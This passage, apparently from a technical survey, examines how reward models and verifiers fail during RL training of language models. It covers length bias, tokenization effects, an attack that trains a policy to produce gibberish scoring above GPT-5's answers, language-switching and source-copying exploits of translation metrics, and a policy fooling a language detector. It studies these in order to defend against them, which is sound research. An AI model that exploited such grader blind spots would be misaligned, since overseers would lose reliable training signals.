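Smaller graders still lose accuracy as texts get longer. The accuracy of Kev-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that outputs probabilities without writing any text, fell from 78.0% at 4K to 59.3% at 8K and 56.1% at 32K. This matters for training, which favours small, fast graders.

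Chen and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with those of human experts on outputs averaging 9,250 tokens, including research reports, stories and scientific surveys. Without a rubric or reference material, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts 46.1% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 59.6% and GLM-5.1 60.9%. A judge also had to match the experts' ties, so these figures are not directly comparable to a 50% guessing rate.

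Length alone does not explain the low agreement. GLM-5.1 matched the experts on 75% of comparisons about the content of surveys, which averaged almost 29,000 tokens, but on only 51% for medical reviews of fewer than 5,000 tokens. Reference material raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy at checking the final answer of a long analysis from 40% to 80%, but lowered GPT-5.2's agreement about survey content from 33% to 23%.

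Neither study moved an error through a response, so whether current judges still have a weak middle remains an open question.

### The preference for length

Many graders also give higher scores to longer responses. Like a preference for flattery, this is mainly a bad standard rather than a blind spot. But the two problems can reinforce each other. If training makes responses longer, some judges will detect fewer errors in them.

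The classic evidence comes from Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), who trained LLaMA-7B in *A Long Way To Go* against reward models built from WebGPT (answers to general questions), Stack (answers to technical questions) and RLCD (conversations). To separate length from other improvements, they sorted responses by length into 20-token bins and measured how much the reward rose within each bin. They also trained policies with a reward based only on how close a response came to a target length.

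| Dataset | Mean tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain within length bins | Win rate over untrained policy, reward model | Win rate over untrained policy, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all the reward gain came from writing longer answers. Policies trained on a length-only reward did almost exactly as well against the untrained policy as those trained on the reward models, but lost slightly more often than they won when the two were compared directly. Language models imitating human annotators judged these comparisons, and they may themselves be biased toward longer answers. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers can be better.

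The preference for longer answers was much stronger in the reward models than in their training data. In WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer in only 55.7% of pairs, yet the correlation between length and the reward model's score was 0.72. Balancing the data by length removed the correlation but left the WebGPT reward model with 52.6% accuracy, close to chance. Balancing worked better on Stack, where the resulting policy wrote shorter answers than before training and still beat the ordinarily trained policy in 57% of comparisons.

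Responses still grow longer in recent training runs, including those that use a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer responses met more of the criteria that require something to be present, such as a particular fact, but length had almost no relationship with meeting criteria that require something to be absent. A rubric that mostly checks for things that should be present therefore tends to favour long responses. The paper presents this as a correlation and does not claim that the rubric caused the growth.

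*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports similar growth in response length on legal and financial tasks, from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, with every grader tested. Its data are not enough to distinguish useful detail from padding. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that length was not the main problem in its medical training runs. One variant's responses were 42% shorter but no more appropriate, so the policy had also learned something harmful that shortening did not remove.

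On fixed test sets, the preference for longer responses varies between graders. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with human annotators in several languages. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than the annotators did, while Qwen2.5-7B favoured them by 1.9 points less. When the annotators saw a tie and a judge did not, the judge chose the longer response 68.7% of the time. In Subramanian's tests, GPT-5.6 without reasoning scored 92.2% when the better response was more elaborate and 83.6% when the worse response was. For Kev-4B the gap was 26 points, but it disappeared when the grader received a reference answer and only had to check whether the response agreed with it.

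Attempts to remove the preference for long answers can overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), an older reward model favoured wordy answers to school mathematics problems, while some of the best recent models penalized them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study in which two methods of reducing the link between length and reward lowered overall accuracy. The failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

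## Tokenization and strings outside the training data

A tokenizer can turn almost any string into tokens, and a reward model returns a score for whatever tokens it receives, even if the string is unlike anything in the preference data, such as a page of random word fragments. The training data gives the reward model little basis for scoring such a string, so the score is hard to predict.

### How a tokenizer splits a word

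Most language models use byte-pair encoding. The vocabulary starts with single characters. Software then scans a large body of text, joins the most frequent neighboring pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. Suppose four of the joins, in order, are h + e, l + l, ll + o and he + llo. The tokenizer encodes "hello" by applying them in the same order:

h·e·l·l·o → he·l·l·o → he·ll·o → he·llo → hello

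The word "hello" ends up as one token, which is its standard split. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) explains that encoding always produces the standard split. But "he" and "llo" stay in the vocabulary, so a policy can also write the word as two tokens.

Different model families also have different vocabularies. In an example from Hugging Face's *Unlocking On-Policy*, one tokenizer has a single token for "Hugging Face" and another needs two. By default, Hugging Face's TRL re-encodes each response with the reward model's own tokenizer, so neither a vocabulary mismatch nor an odd split by the policy affects the reward model. Altering the text itself can still break familiar words into unfamiliar pieces, which may change how a model processes them.

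The token count can also change. If the grader's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens than the policy's, a response of 1,800 tokens becomes 2,160 and no longer fits a 2,000-token input limit. A developer who checked only the policy's token count would not notice.

### Markers that vanish in decoding

When TRL decodes a response for a reward model, it drops the tokens flagged as special in the tokenizer. The forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?* includes a list of token flags in which the markers that open and close a model's reasoning don't have this flag, so they stay in the text. The end-of-turn marker is usually dropped. CharlieFRuan (2025), a developer of the training library SkyRL, reports in *Skip special tokens for sglang when decoding token ids* that, as a result, the text output for Qwen models lacks the end-of-turn marker, while the list of token IDs still has it.

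In the notation for blind spots, $T$ merges responses that differ only in flagged tokens. Suppose one response ends with the end-of-turn marker, and another has the same words but stopped because it hit the generation limit. After decoding, the two are identical, and the reward model's template may then add its own end marker to both. The reward model can detect that the second response is unfinished only if the wording is visibly incomplete. It also can't penalize a stray special token in the middle of a response, although this is harmless if the users' software drops the token too.

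### Re-tokenization errors in training systems

The training update, unlike the reward model, needs the policy's original tokens, and software for training agents can easily lose them. After each output, the software decodes the tokens into text to look for a tool call, stores that text and encodes the whole conversation again for the next round. *No More Retokenization Drift*, a vLLM blog post by the team behind Microsoft Research's agent-training framework, Agent Lightning, gives the example of a policy that writes "HAVING" as H + AVING, which is re-encoded as HAV + ING. The text is the same, so the reward is unaffected, but the update now changes the probability of "HAV", a token the policy never chose.

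NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* lists similar errors, such as "Ski" + "nny" being re-tokenized as "Skin" + "ny", and warns that too much mismatch between generation and training typically crashes a run. TRL's tool-calling loop had a bug of this kind until March 2026, when the developer qgallouedec (2026) fixed it in *Fix re-tokenization bug in tool-calling loop by concatenating token IDs*.

These errors seem to be rare. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) decoded and re-encoded responses from four models. Up to 5.2% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's responses on school mathematics came back with different tokens, compared with less than 0.4% in every other setting. The affected responses differed in only a few tokens, so at most 0.08% of all tokens changed.

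A small change in tokenization can have a large effect on a single update. Dong and Qin took batches of eight responses to addition problems and split about one token in 25 into two pieces with the same text. This moved the update 56% as far as replacing the whole batch did. The splitting rate was about 50 times the highest rate of natural errors they found. They also trained 18 pairs of policies on fixed responses, splitting a tenth of the tokens for one policy in each pair. The policy with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs, but the 95% interval for its average lead of 1.6 percentage points included zero (−1.2 to 3.8).

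Converting a tool call into structured data and back can change the text as well, and did so for all nine calls that Dong and Qin tested. Often only the spacing differs, but the Agent Lightning team points out that some parsers also repair broken JSON, the format in which models usually write tool calls. If the grader receives the repaired version, a broken call and a correct one can earn the same reward. Training would not penalize the error, which would resurface in any system with a stricter parser.

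The usual remedy is to keep the policy's original token IDs throughout training. *T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) did this for an agent that operates a computer terminal over as many as 300 rounds. A check of 1,402 samples found no mismatches among the tokens used for the update. *T1* also made training use the same parts of the network as generation. Together, the two changes cut the average gap in log-probability between training and generation from 0.021 to 0.013. The paper doesn't report how much each change contributed.

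A reward model from another family must not receive these token IDs directly. The same ID stands for a different piece of text in each tokenizer, so a sensible answer would reach the reward model as gibberish.

### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Researchers can test a reward model on every possible one-token response. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models based on Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those based on Gemma. Both include word fragments, emoji, pieces of code and control tokens.

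In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a small number scored much higher. One Llama-based model gave "freedom" its highest score, 3.36, and scored many code fragments near the bottom, at about −11. A Gemma-based model from the same developer gave high scores to "love" and "wonder" and its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence.

Tokenizers often have separate tokens for a word with and without a space in front, but spacing made little difference to the scores. The Gemma-based model gave two versions of "love" scores of 4.34 and 4.31, on a scale that ran from about −9.6 to 4.6.

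Other results are harder to justify. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers accounted for how positive or negative each word was, this held clearly in five of the ten models for the "greatest" question and in eight when they asked for the worst thing ever. A few tokens also scored well as both the best thing and the worst, including "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realization that strangers have lives as vivid as one's own. This suggests that the reward model was responding more to the word itself than to whether it answered the question.

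Part of this comes from the base language model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that Llama-based reward models favor words about agency, while Gemma-based ones favor words about communion, or connection with others. The same difference appeared in the base models. Preference training therefore leaves some earlier associations in place, and two reward models with the same base may share oddities.

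Tokens that a model has barely encountered are a more extreme case. Developers fix a model's vocabulary before training, so it can include strings that hardly occur in the training text, as well as placeholders reserved for later use. Each token starts with an arbitrary internal vector that training adjusts mainly when the token appears, so the model's reaction to a very rare token is difficult to predict. The preference for common words suggests that a rare token on its own tends to lower the score, but Christian and colleagues measured frequency in English, not in the models' training data.

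An exhaustive search also becomes impractical almost immediately as responses get longer. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows over 16 billion two-token responses, so researchers have to search longer strings selectively.

### Training a policy to write gibberish

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning as the search method. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2.

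A policy that starts from an ordinary language model writes readable text, and training mostly reinforces variations on what it already writes. To search elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues inserted a fixed mapping between the policy and the reward model. The mapping replaces each of the policy's tokens with another token, so that a normal sentence reaches the reward model as nonsense. If the policy writes $o$, the mapping is $\Phi$ and $D$ is decoding with the reward model's tokenizer, the reward for prompt $x$ is

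$$\tilde{R} = R\big(x,\; D(\Phi(o))\big)$$

GRPO then adjusts the probabilities of the policy's original tokens. The policy never receives the mapped text and learns only which of its own tokens lead to a higher score.

The researchers tried two mappings. With identity mapping, the policy and the reward model come from different families but the token numbers stay the same, so a number that represents one token in Qwen's vocabulary represents an unrelated one in Llama's. With random permutation, both models have the same tokenizer, and a fixed random shuffle of the vocabulary replaces each token with another, except designated special tokens.

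They trained on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight responses of up to 2,048 tokens per prompt. They then tested each policy on 100 new prompts, again with eight responses each, and compared the scores with those of GPT-5's answers. They also scored strings of 2,048 tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The table shows the mean reward, with the share of responses that scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same prompt in parentheses. It includes a second reward model, based on Qwen3-8B, whose scores are on a different scale.

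| Response | Llama reward model | Qwen reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1.0%) |
| Identity mapping | +33.64 (97.6%) | +16.86 (97.9%) |
| Random permutation | +43.78 (100%) | +14.81 (92.9%) |

One prompt was a request for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The response from the permutation setting repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "Concat" among fragments of several languages. The Llama reward model scored this response 43.75 and GPT-5's story 30.63.

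Text does not get a high reward just for being unfamiliar. Random strings scored far below GPT-5's answers, even though they contain many more rare tokens than normal writing. The permuted responses also scored badly before training, with a mean of −18.15, and reinforcement learning had to find particular patterns that score well.

Barely trained tokens may have helped in the identity setting. Qwen's token IDs go past 151,000, while Llama's stop at about 128,000, so Zhang and colleagues replaced every higher ID with the last one in Llama's vocabulary. Their published example from this setting repeats the name of a reserved placeholder. That placeholder appears to be the last token in Llama's vocabulary, in which case more than 20,000 Qwen tokens would produce it.

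But such placeholders are not necessary. The published permutation example is mostly programming terms and ordinary word fragments, and the permutation attack scored even higher on the Llama reward model. Yet code fragments were among the worst one-word answers for one of the models that Christian and colleagues tested. The reward models and prompts differ, but the contrast suggests that scores for single tokens are poor predictors of scores for long sequences.

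### The jump after 1,792 tokens

Zhang and colleagues also cut the identity-mapped responses at intervals of 256 tokens and scored the remaining text. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and longer ones fluctuated at modest positive values. The mean score rose from about +7 at 1,792 tokens to more than +30 at the full 2,048.

The researchers suggest that the extreme score emerges only when the sequence is long enough. But 2,048 tokens was also the generation limit during training, and only complete responses were scored, so the policy was never rewarded for making the first 1,792 tokens score well by themselves. It could have learned to put a decisive pattern anywhere in the last 256 tokens. The ending may also have extra influence because this kind of reward model computes its score at the last token.

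Training another policy with a limit of 1,024 tokens would help separate these explanations. If its responses also scored highly only when complete, the jump would depend on the training length rather than on a fixed length at which the reward model fails. Scoring the last 256 tokens alone would show whether a high score also requires the earlier text. The study reports neither test, and it examined length only for identity mapping on the Llama reward model.

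### Could ordinary training end up there?

The attack shows that two strong reward models give very high scores to some kinds of gibberish. It doesn't show that a normal policy would find this gibberish, because the mapping changed where the search began. The search started from a mean score of −18.15, which many changes could raise. An ordinary policy starts with readable answers that probably score much better, so a few nonsensical words would more likely lower its reward than raise it. Training would then push the policy back towards readable text before it found a high-scoring pattern.

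This is an inference, since the study didn't score partly garbled answers. It fits the arithmetic experiments, in which a policy that never wrote the word "python" could not exploit a verifier that rewarded the word. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier attack, Adv-RM, trained a policy against reward models without a mapping and produced readable responses. Still, policies can learn strange strings when each small step increases the reward. In the arithmetic experiments, one OLMo policy learned to insert repetitive English words that fooled a language detector.

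Zhang and colleagues also turned off the penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which is less unusual than the mapping. Yang and colleagues disabled it for T1 because the frozen comparison model used different parts of its network than the policy did, so the policy would have been penalized for differences unrelated to its behavior. One recipe in Hugging Face's TRL documentation sets the penalty's weight to zero, and another sets it to 0.001. But T1 was rewarded for passing executable tests, which gibberish would fail, and a missing penalty matters more when the grader is a reward model that might score gibberish highly.

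A very small penalty might not have stopped the attack either. If the starting model gives a token a probability of 1 in 100,000 and the trained policy writes it almost every time, the log-probabilities differ by about 11.5. At a weight of 0.001, the penalty acts roughly like subtracting 0.0115 from the token's advantage, while GRPO's advantages are typically around 1. A much larger weight would keep the policy closer to its original text, which scored poorly after the mapping.

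An ordinary run could plausibly reproduce the identity setting by accident if a programmer passed token numbers straight to a reward model from another family, without decoding them and re-encoding the text. The reward model would then receive the same kind of scrambled input as in the attack, and the reward might climb steadily while the policy's real responses deteriorated. No published report seems to describe such a run. Reading a few decoded responses, both as the policy wrote them and as the reward model received them, would expose the mistake.

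## Languages the grader knows poorly

Developers train and test most reward models on English text. A reward model usually starts from a language model that has learned many languages, so it can process an answer in Greek. But its preference data may include few or no Greek answers, in which case it has to apply what it learned from English pairs and may rank Greek answers less accurately. Tokenizers add a separate problem, because they split text in most other languages into more tokens than the equivalent English text.

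### One response in two languages

Tokenizers split words into smaller pieces when the language is rare in their training text. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the Qwen3 models needed 31.4% more tokens for Russian than for the same text in English, and almost exactly as many for Chinese as for English. The difference can be much larger for languages with little text online.

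Suppose a language needs three times as many tokens as English, and the grader accepts at most 2,000 tokens for the prompt and response together. Software cuts any excess from the end.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 200 tokens | 600 tokens |
| Response | 1,500 tokens | 4,500 tokens |
| Part of the response the grader receives | 1,500 tokens (100%) | 1,400 tokens (31%) |

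A false figure at token 1,000 of the English response would be near token 3,000 in the other language, far past the cutoff. Even at the Russian ratio, the grader would miss about the last 12% of the response.

Generation limits are also tighter in a language that needs more tokens for the same text. *DAPO* applies a graded length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens, so a correct 6,000-token solution in English keeps its full reward of 1. In a language that needs three times as many tokens, the same solution would take 18,000 and earn only 0.61. The reward would favour reasoning in English even if the verifier made no mistakes in either language.

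### The first broad measurement

*M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) translated the English benchmark RewardBench into 23 languages with Google Translate. People then checked the translations and removed prompts that had several errors or depended on English-specific concepts. About 2,900 pairs per language remained, covering chat, safety and reasoning. A smaller set tested whether graders could pick the better of two translations.

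Generative judges scored 3% lower on average in other languages than in English, while reward models scored more than 8% lower. The judges included much larger models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, but size doesn't fully explain the difference. Gemma 2 9B, used as a judge, scored between 74.3% and 77.8% in every language. URM, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, ranged from 79.8% in Spanish to 64.0% in Hebrew.

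Accuracy tended to be higher in languages with more available data. Averaged over all the graders, it was highest in Portuguese (68.7%) and lowest in Arabic (62.8%). Among the ten best graders, accuracy on reasoning tasks fell by only about 2 points on average, perhaps because code and formulas change little in translation.

Part of the gap may come from the translations. When Gureja and colleagues replaced a weaker translation system with Google Translate, scores rose by 1 to 3 points, which is close to the judges' entire loss but too small to explain the reward models' loss. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish also checked a sample of the preferences. They agreed with the original labels on 80% to 87% of pairs at first and on 94% to 98% after the researchers refined the data. The refinement included discussing disagreements with the annotators and updating labels, so the second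 figure is not fully independent.

*CroCo* (2026), which trains models on preferences between their own responses in different languages, reports that two newer graders, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B and the judge Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, beat the original results on M-RewardBench. But a higher average does not show that the gap to English has closed, and the benchmark's translated English questions can't test preferences that differ between cultures.

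*mR3* (2025), which introduces multilingual judges that reason before scoring, describes MM-Eval, a benchmark that covers 18 languages in its main parts and 122 in its largest part. *Lost in Translation* (2026) tests judges of images and text on a benchmark translated into 25 languages.

### When a switch of language would pay

A policy gains reward by switching languages only if its response scores higher in the other language. Low grader accuracy alone does not create this incentive. If a grader ranked Greek responses at random, training would teach the policy little about writing good Greek, but it would not push the policy towards Greek.

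Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, used four judges and four reward models to score the same content in 23 languages, including English. On a scale from 1 to 5, the judges' average score was 3.71 in Hindi and 3.25 in English. The reward models' average score was lowest in English, and their scores tended to rise as a language's share of web text fell (a rank correlation of −0.81). GPT-4.1-mini and a reasoning version of Qwen3-32B showed the same pattern.

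Tests of ranking accuracy can miss differences in how a reward model scores responses across languages. On safety questions, a Llama-based Skywork reward model ranked 93% of English pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly. With a single passing score for all languages, 23% of the English responses passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. A response that accepted the premise of the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" scored −4.51 in English and +3.57 in Ukrainian.

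GRPO would cancel a constant bonus for Ukrainian if every response in a group were in Ukrainian, but the bonus matters when a group mixes languages. If three responses scored −4.51 and the same text in Ukrainian scored +3.57, the Ukrainian one would get an advantage of +1.5 and the others −0.5 each. The update would then reinforce switching to Ukrainian.

The study does not show that this would happen in training. Zhou and colleagues translated both the prompt and the response, but a policy can change only the language of its response, and a grader might penalize a Ukrainian answer to an English question. They also used only the worse response from each pair to compare scores across languages. A grader that detects fewer faults in Hindi would score bad Hindi responses too generously, but it might not favour good ones. The content may also not match exactly across languages, because the M-RewardBench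 paper says the translations came from Google Translate, although Zhou and colleagues describe them as professional human work.

The cause is also uncertain. Zhou and colleagues suggest that graders give higher scores when they are less certain what good text looks like. They measured uncertainty by adding up how improbable each token was according to the underlying language model, and this total correlated strongly with the score across languages (+0.81). But the average per token hardly varied between languages, so the total largely reflects the number of tokens, and a preference for length could produce much of the same correlation. Measures that don't depend on token counts, such as disagreement among repeated judgments, also rose with the score, which supports the uncertainty explanation. Within a single language, however, chat responses that were harder to predict tended to score lower,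 so uncertainty can't be the whole cause.

No published training run seems to show a policy switching to a language in which its grader misses more faults. The Qwen policy that learned to do arithmetic in Chinese did so because of a planted rule against English. In ordinary training, a policy may answer English questions in Ukrainian too rarely for the update to reinforce the switch. The problem would be more likely to appear in runs with prompts in many languages or policies that already mix languages.

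### Reasoning that drifts between languages

A verifier that checks only the final answer does not check what language the reasoning is in. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that models mix languages mainly in their reasoning, and more so on harder tasks, while their final answers tend to stay in the user's language.

Reinforcement learning can make a model mix languages more often. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), a small model's language mixing on English mathematics problems rose from 25% to 100% during training. Within groups, mixed-language responses received higher rewards on average than those in one language, so GRPO made mixing more likely. If the verifier graded correctly, the mixed-language responses deserved the extra reward. *x1* (2026) also found slightly larger gains where mixing had increased, but the differences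 were below one percentage point.

Li and colleagues trained a policy with rewards that depended on language and with rewards that did not. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on about 43,000 worked solutions in six languages, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems in the same languages. The table gives averages for Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian.

| Stage | Correct answers | Reasoning in the requested language | Looping or cut off |
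|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% |
| After fine-tuning | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% |
| Then trained for correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Then trained for correctness and language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% |

When trained for correctness alone, the model went back to reasoning in English. One likely reason is that, after fine-tuning, it left only 3.2% of its English responses unfinished, so switching to English would have raised its reward. The policy moved into the language most graders know best, which is the opposite of the feared escape into a language they know poorly. The verifier judged the answers properly, but a user who had asked for Spanish reasoning got English. The comparison used one run per reward and 70 test problems, though the 91-point gap is too large to attribute to chance.

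### The price of a language reward

A language-consistency reward gives the policy a higher score for reasoning in the requested language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested one on a 7-billion-parameter model. Language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. Adding the reward left mathematics scores comparable and slightly lowered coding scores.

The loss was larger in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-8B-Base to solve mathematics problems in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai. The paper's own method first rewarded responses with at least 10% of the reasoning steps in the target language, then gradually raised the threshold to 95%. The results are averages over the five languages on MMATH, a set of competition and other mathematics problems.

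| Reward | Correct answers | Steps in the target language |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 40.0% | 7.3% |
| Correctness plus a bonus for the target language | 31.8% | 98.2% |
| Correctness plus a gradually rising language threshold | 38.3% | 97.6% |

The simple bonus lowered accuracy by 8 points. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the language reward barely lowered accuracy compared with training for correctness alone. About five-sixths of their fine-tuning data was non-English, compared with about 9% for Wang and colleagues' first two runs. Li and colleagues' policy had therefore probably learned more about reasoning in the target languages before the reward required it. The gradual method used different fine-tuning data from the other two, so the threshold may not be the only reason for its higher accuracy.

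Language rewards can be exploited too. In the first phase of Li and colleagues' language training, the reward was

$$R = 0.7\,C + 0.3\,\ell$$

Here $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\ell$ is the fraction of the text in the requested language. A wrong answer entirely in the requested language gets a reward of 0.3, so language is the only source of reward on problems the policy can't solve. Between 44% and 82% of all the reward in this phase went to wrong answers. For the second phase, the researchers changed the reward to $C(0.7 + 0.3\,\ell)$, which is 0 for any wrong answer.

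Another policy learned to get past a language detector. *Think Natively* (2025) introduced M-Thinker, a method that rewards reasoning that matches an English solution and subtracts 1 from the reward if the reasoning or answer is in the wrong language. When Wang and colleagues reproduced it, the policy often wrote supposedly Thai reasoning full of Chinese and English words. They conclude that it had learned to include just enough Thai to satisfy a detector that classified each response as a whole. When they raised the required proportion of target-language steps from 80% to 95%, the share of M-Thinker's responses that were both correct and in the target language fell from 38.2% to 22.9%. For their own method, the share fell only from 37.9% to 34.3%.

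### Translation metrics that accept the wrong language

Translation offers the clearest case of a policy switching language for reward. Researchers often score translations with trained models, some of which need only the source text and the translation. Such a model can't determine whether the translation is in the right language unless the software also supplies the target language.

A metric can be lenient even when it receives a correct reference translation. In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) replaced a system's Russian translations of English sentences with the same system's Ukrainian or Chinese translations.

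| Text scored as a Russian translation | COMET score |
|---|---|
| Russian translation | 0.853 |
| Ukrainian translation | 0.797 |
| Chinese translation | 0.536 |
| Unrelated Russian sentence | 0.463 |
| Empty text | 0.316 |

Switching to Ukrainian would lower the score of a policy that translates well into Russian. But it would raise the score of a policy whose Russian translations score below 0.797, if its Ukrainian translations are as good as those in the test. The incentive to switch is therefore greatest where the policy is weak in the requested language.

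In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train models on language pairs that each model translated poorly. The reward came from MetricX, which received only the source and the translation. For LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, the share of translations in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. MetricX gave a perfect score to a copy of the source sentence, so the policy could earn a high reward without translating.

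Ordinary training exploited this blind spot without a planted trigger. MetricX could not check whether the output was in the target language, however well it handled each language, so this case differs from one where output escapes scrutiny because it is in a language the grader handles poorly.

Adding a language detector and giving the lowest possible reward for a wrong language cut the share to 3.96%. But translations into the tested languages still overlapped less with human references than the original model's did, scoring 13.71 on spBLEU compared with 18.81. Liu and colleagues attribute this to translations that added material that was not in the source. They therefore added a reward for matching words between the source and the translation, which raised the score to 20.87. That reward also encouraged the model to copy source words into the translation, and the detector often missed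 the mixed-language text. The final method uses a second detector to find and remove the mixed-in passages before scoring.

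## Formats the grader cannot read

A rule-based verifier recognises a right answer only if its programmers anticipated how the policy would write it. Language-model judges can handle more formats, but some also accept text that contains no answer, and policies have learned to write such text.

### Extraction, normalisation and comparison

Each of a mathematical verifier's three steps, extraction, normalisation and comparison, can go wrong.

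Verifiers differ widely in how well they extract a boxed answer. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) gave boxed answers to several verifiers. One accepted 75.1% of them and another 8.0%. A third accepted none because it only normalises text and leaves extraction to other software. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that extraction alone can shift scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points. They also mention policies that learned to append `\boxed{}` to get past a verifier, which is harmless as long as the box contains the policy's real answer.

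Normalisation removes differences that don't affect the meaning. In LaTeX, `\dfrac{1}{2}` and `\frac{1}{2}` are the same fraction printed at different sizes, and a full stop after either doesn't change its value. If the normalisation rules miss such a difference, the verifier rejects a correct answer. The rules can also remove too much. A program that deletes all units would accept "5 cm" for a reference answer of "5", but it would also accept "5 cm" when the reference is "5 m".

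A grader may compare answers as text, as numbers, or with algebra software that tests whether two expressions are equal. Whether two answers match can also depend on the question. An answer of 45° is right when the reference is π/4 and the question asks for an angle, but a program that compares 45 with 0.785 rejects it.

A numerical tolerance can cause the opposite error, making a verifier accept wrong answers. One of the verifiers in Xin's audit treated two numbers as equal if they differed by no more than 0.01%. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and rejected all such answers for smaller references. For a reference of 1,000,000, this rule would accept any whole number from 999,900 to 1,000,100. The planted 10% tolerance that held back learning in the arithmetic experiments was a thousand times wider, so this one would be much harder for a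 policy to exploit.

### Two audits of rejected answers

Xin started with 4,990 reference answers and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning 1/3 into 12/36. A verifier that rejects such a rewrite is certainly wrong, so nobody needs to judge the case. The audit, which also included some deliberately wrong answers, covered 43 kinds of change and 307,420 verdicts.

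| Verifier | Equivalent answers accepted | Largest source of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser from DeepSeekMath | 95.2% | Spacing and punctuation (50.3%) |
| Three-stage checker (text, numbers, algebra) | 87.3% | Unreduced fractions (52.0%) |
| Math-Verify, set to extract LaTeX | 79.9% | Spacing and punctuation (93.0%) |
| Math-Verify, set to extract plain expressions | 53.8% | Spacing and punctuation (74.1%) |

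The two settings of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library, gave different results on 49.9% of the rewritten answers. Both rejected `\frac{1}{2}` when a full stop followed it. Basic text cleaning would fix most of the failures Xin found, although Hugging Face had earlier blamed such failures on the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

The paper describes the inputs as identical, but Xin scored each verifier only on the formats it is meant to handle, so the four percentages cover somewhat different sets of answers. They also can't be treated as error rates in training, because policies don't write every variant equally often. For example, a full stop usually comes after the closing brace of a box, so extraction would already have removed it.

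Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, audited responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times. Prime Verifier, a rule-based program common in training, rejected about 226,000 of the responses with a boxed answer. The researchers had two language models check these rejections and counted a response as correct only if both accepted it. By this standard, 87,000 of the rejected responses, or 38.5%, were correct. They then reviewed 200 of the 87,000 by hand and disagreed with the models on one.

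This figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all the model's responses, as the abstract says. The 87,000 correct responses that the verifier rejected are about 9% of the roughly one million total. Even if every response it accepted was correct, the verifier rejected about 10% of all correct responses, and the real rate is probably higher.

The most common cause of false negatives was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and then differences in notation, such as an interval in the answer and an inequality in the reference. In training runs on 5,000 hard problems, about 20% of responses were false negatives. Early in training, the verifier found no correct response to half of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%. For the 15% where only the verifier found none, the policy had written at least one right answer, but all eight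 responses got the same reward and so gave GRPO no training signal.

Xu and colleagues then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck only the answers that the rules reject. With this second check, Qwen2.5-7B's average on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5%. Most of the gain came from a benchmark of hard-to-verify answers, where the score rose from 58.6% to 68.7%, while the MATH score rose by one point. The researchers had chosen training problems known to produce false negatives, so the benefit may be smaller on ordinary data.

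### When there is no verdict

Sometimes the grader returns no usable verdict. Algebra software may crash or time out, and a judge may write a verdict that the parser can't read, as fine-tuned judges often did on long responses. Xin counted crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. The three-stage checker returned no verdict on 12.7% of the equivalent answers, including all the sets and intervals, and accepted the rest.

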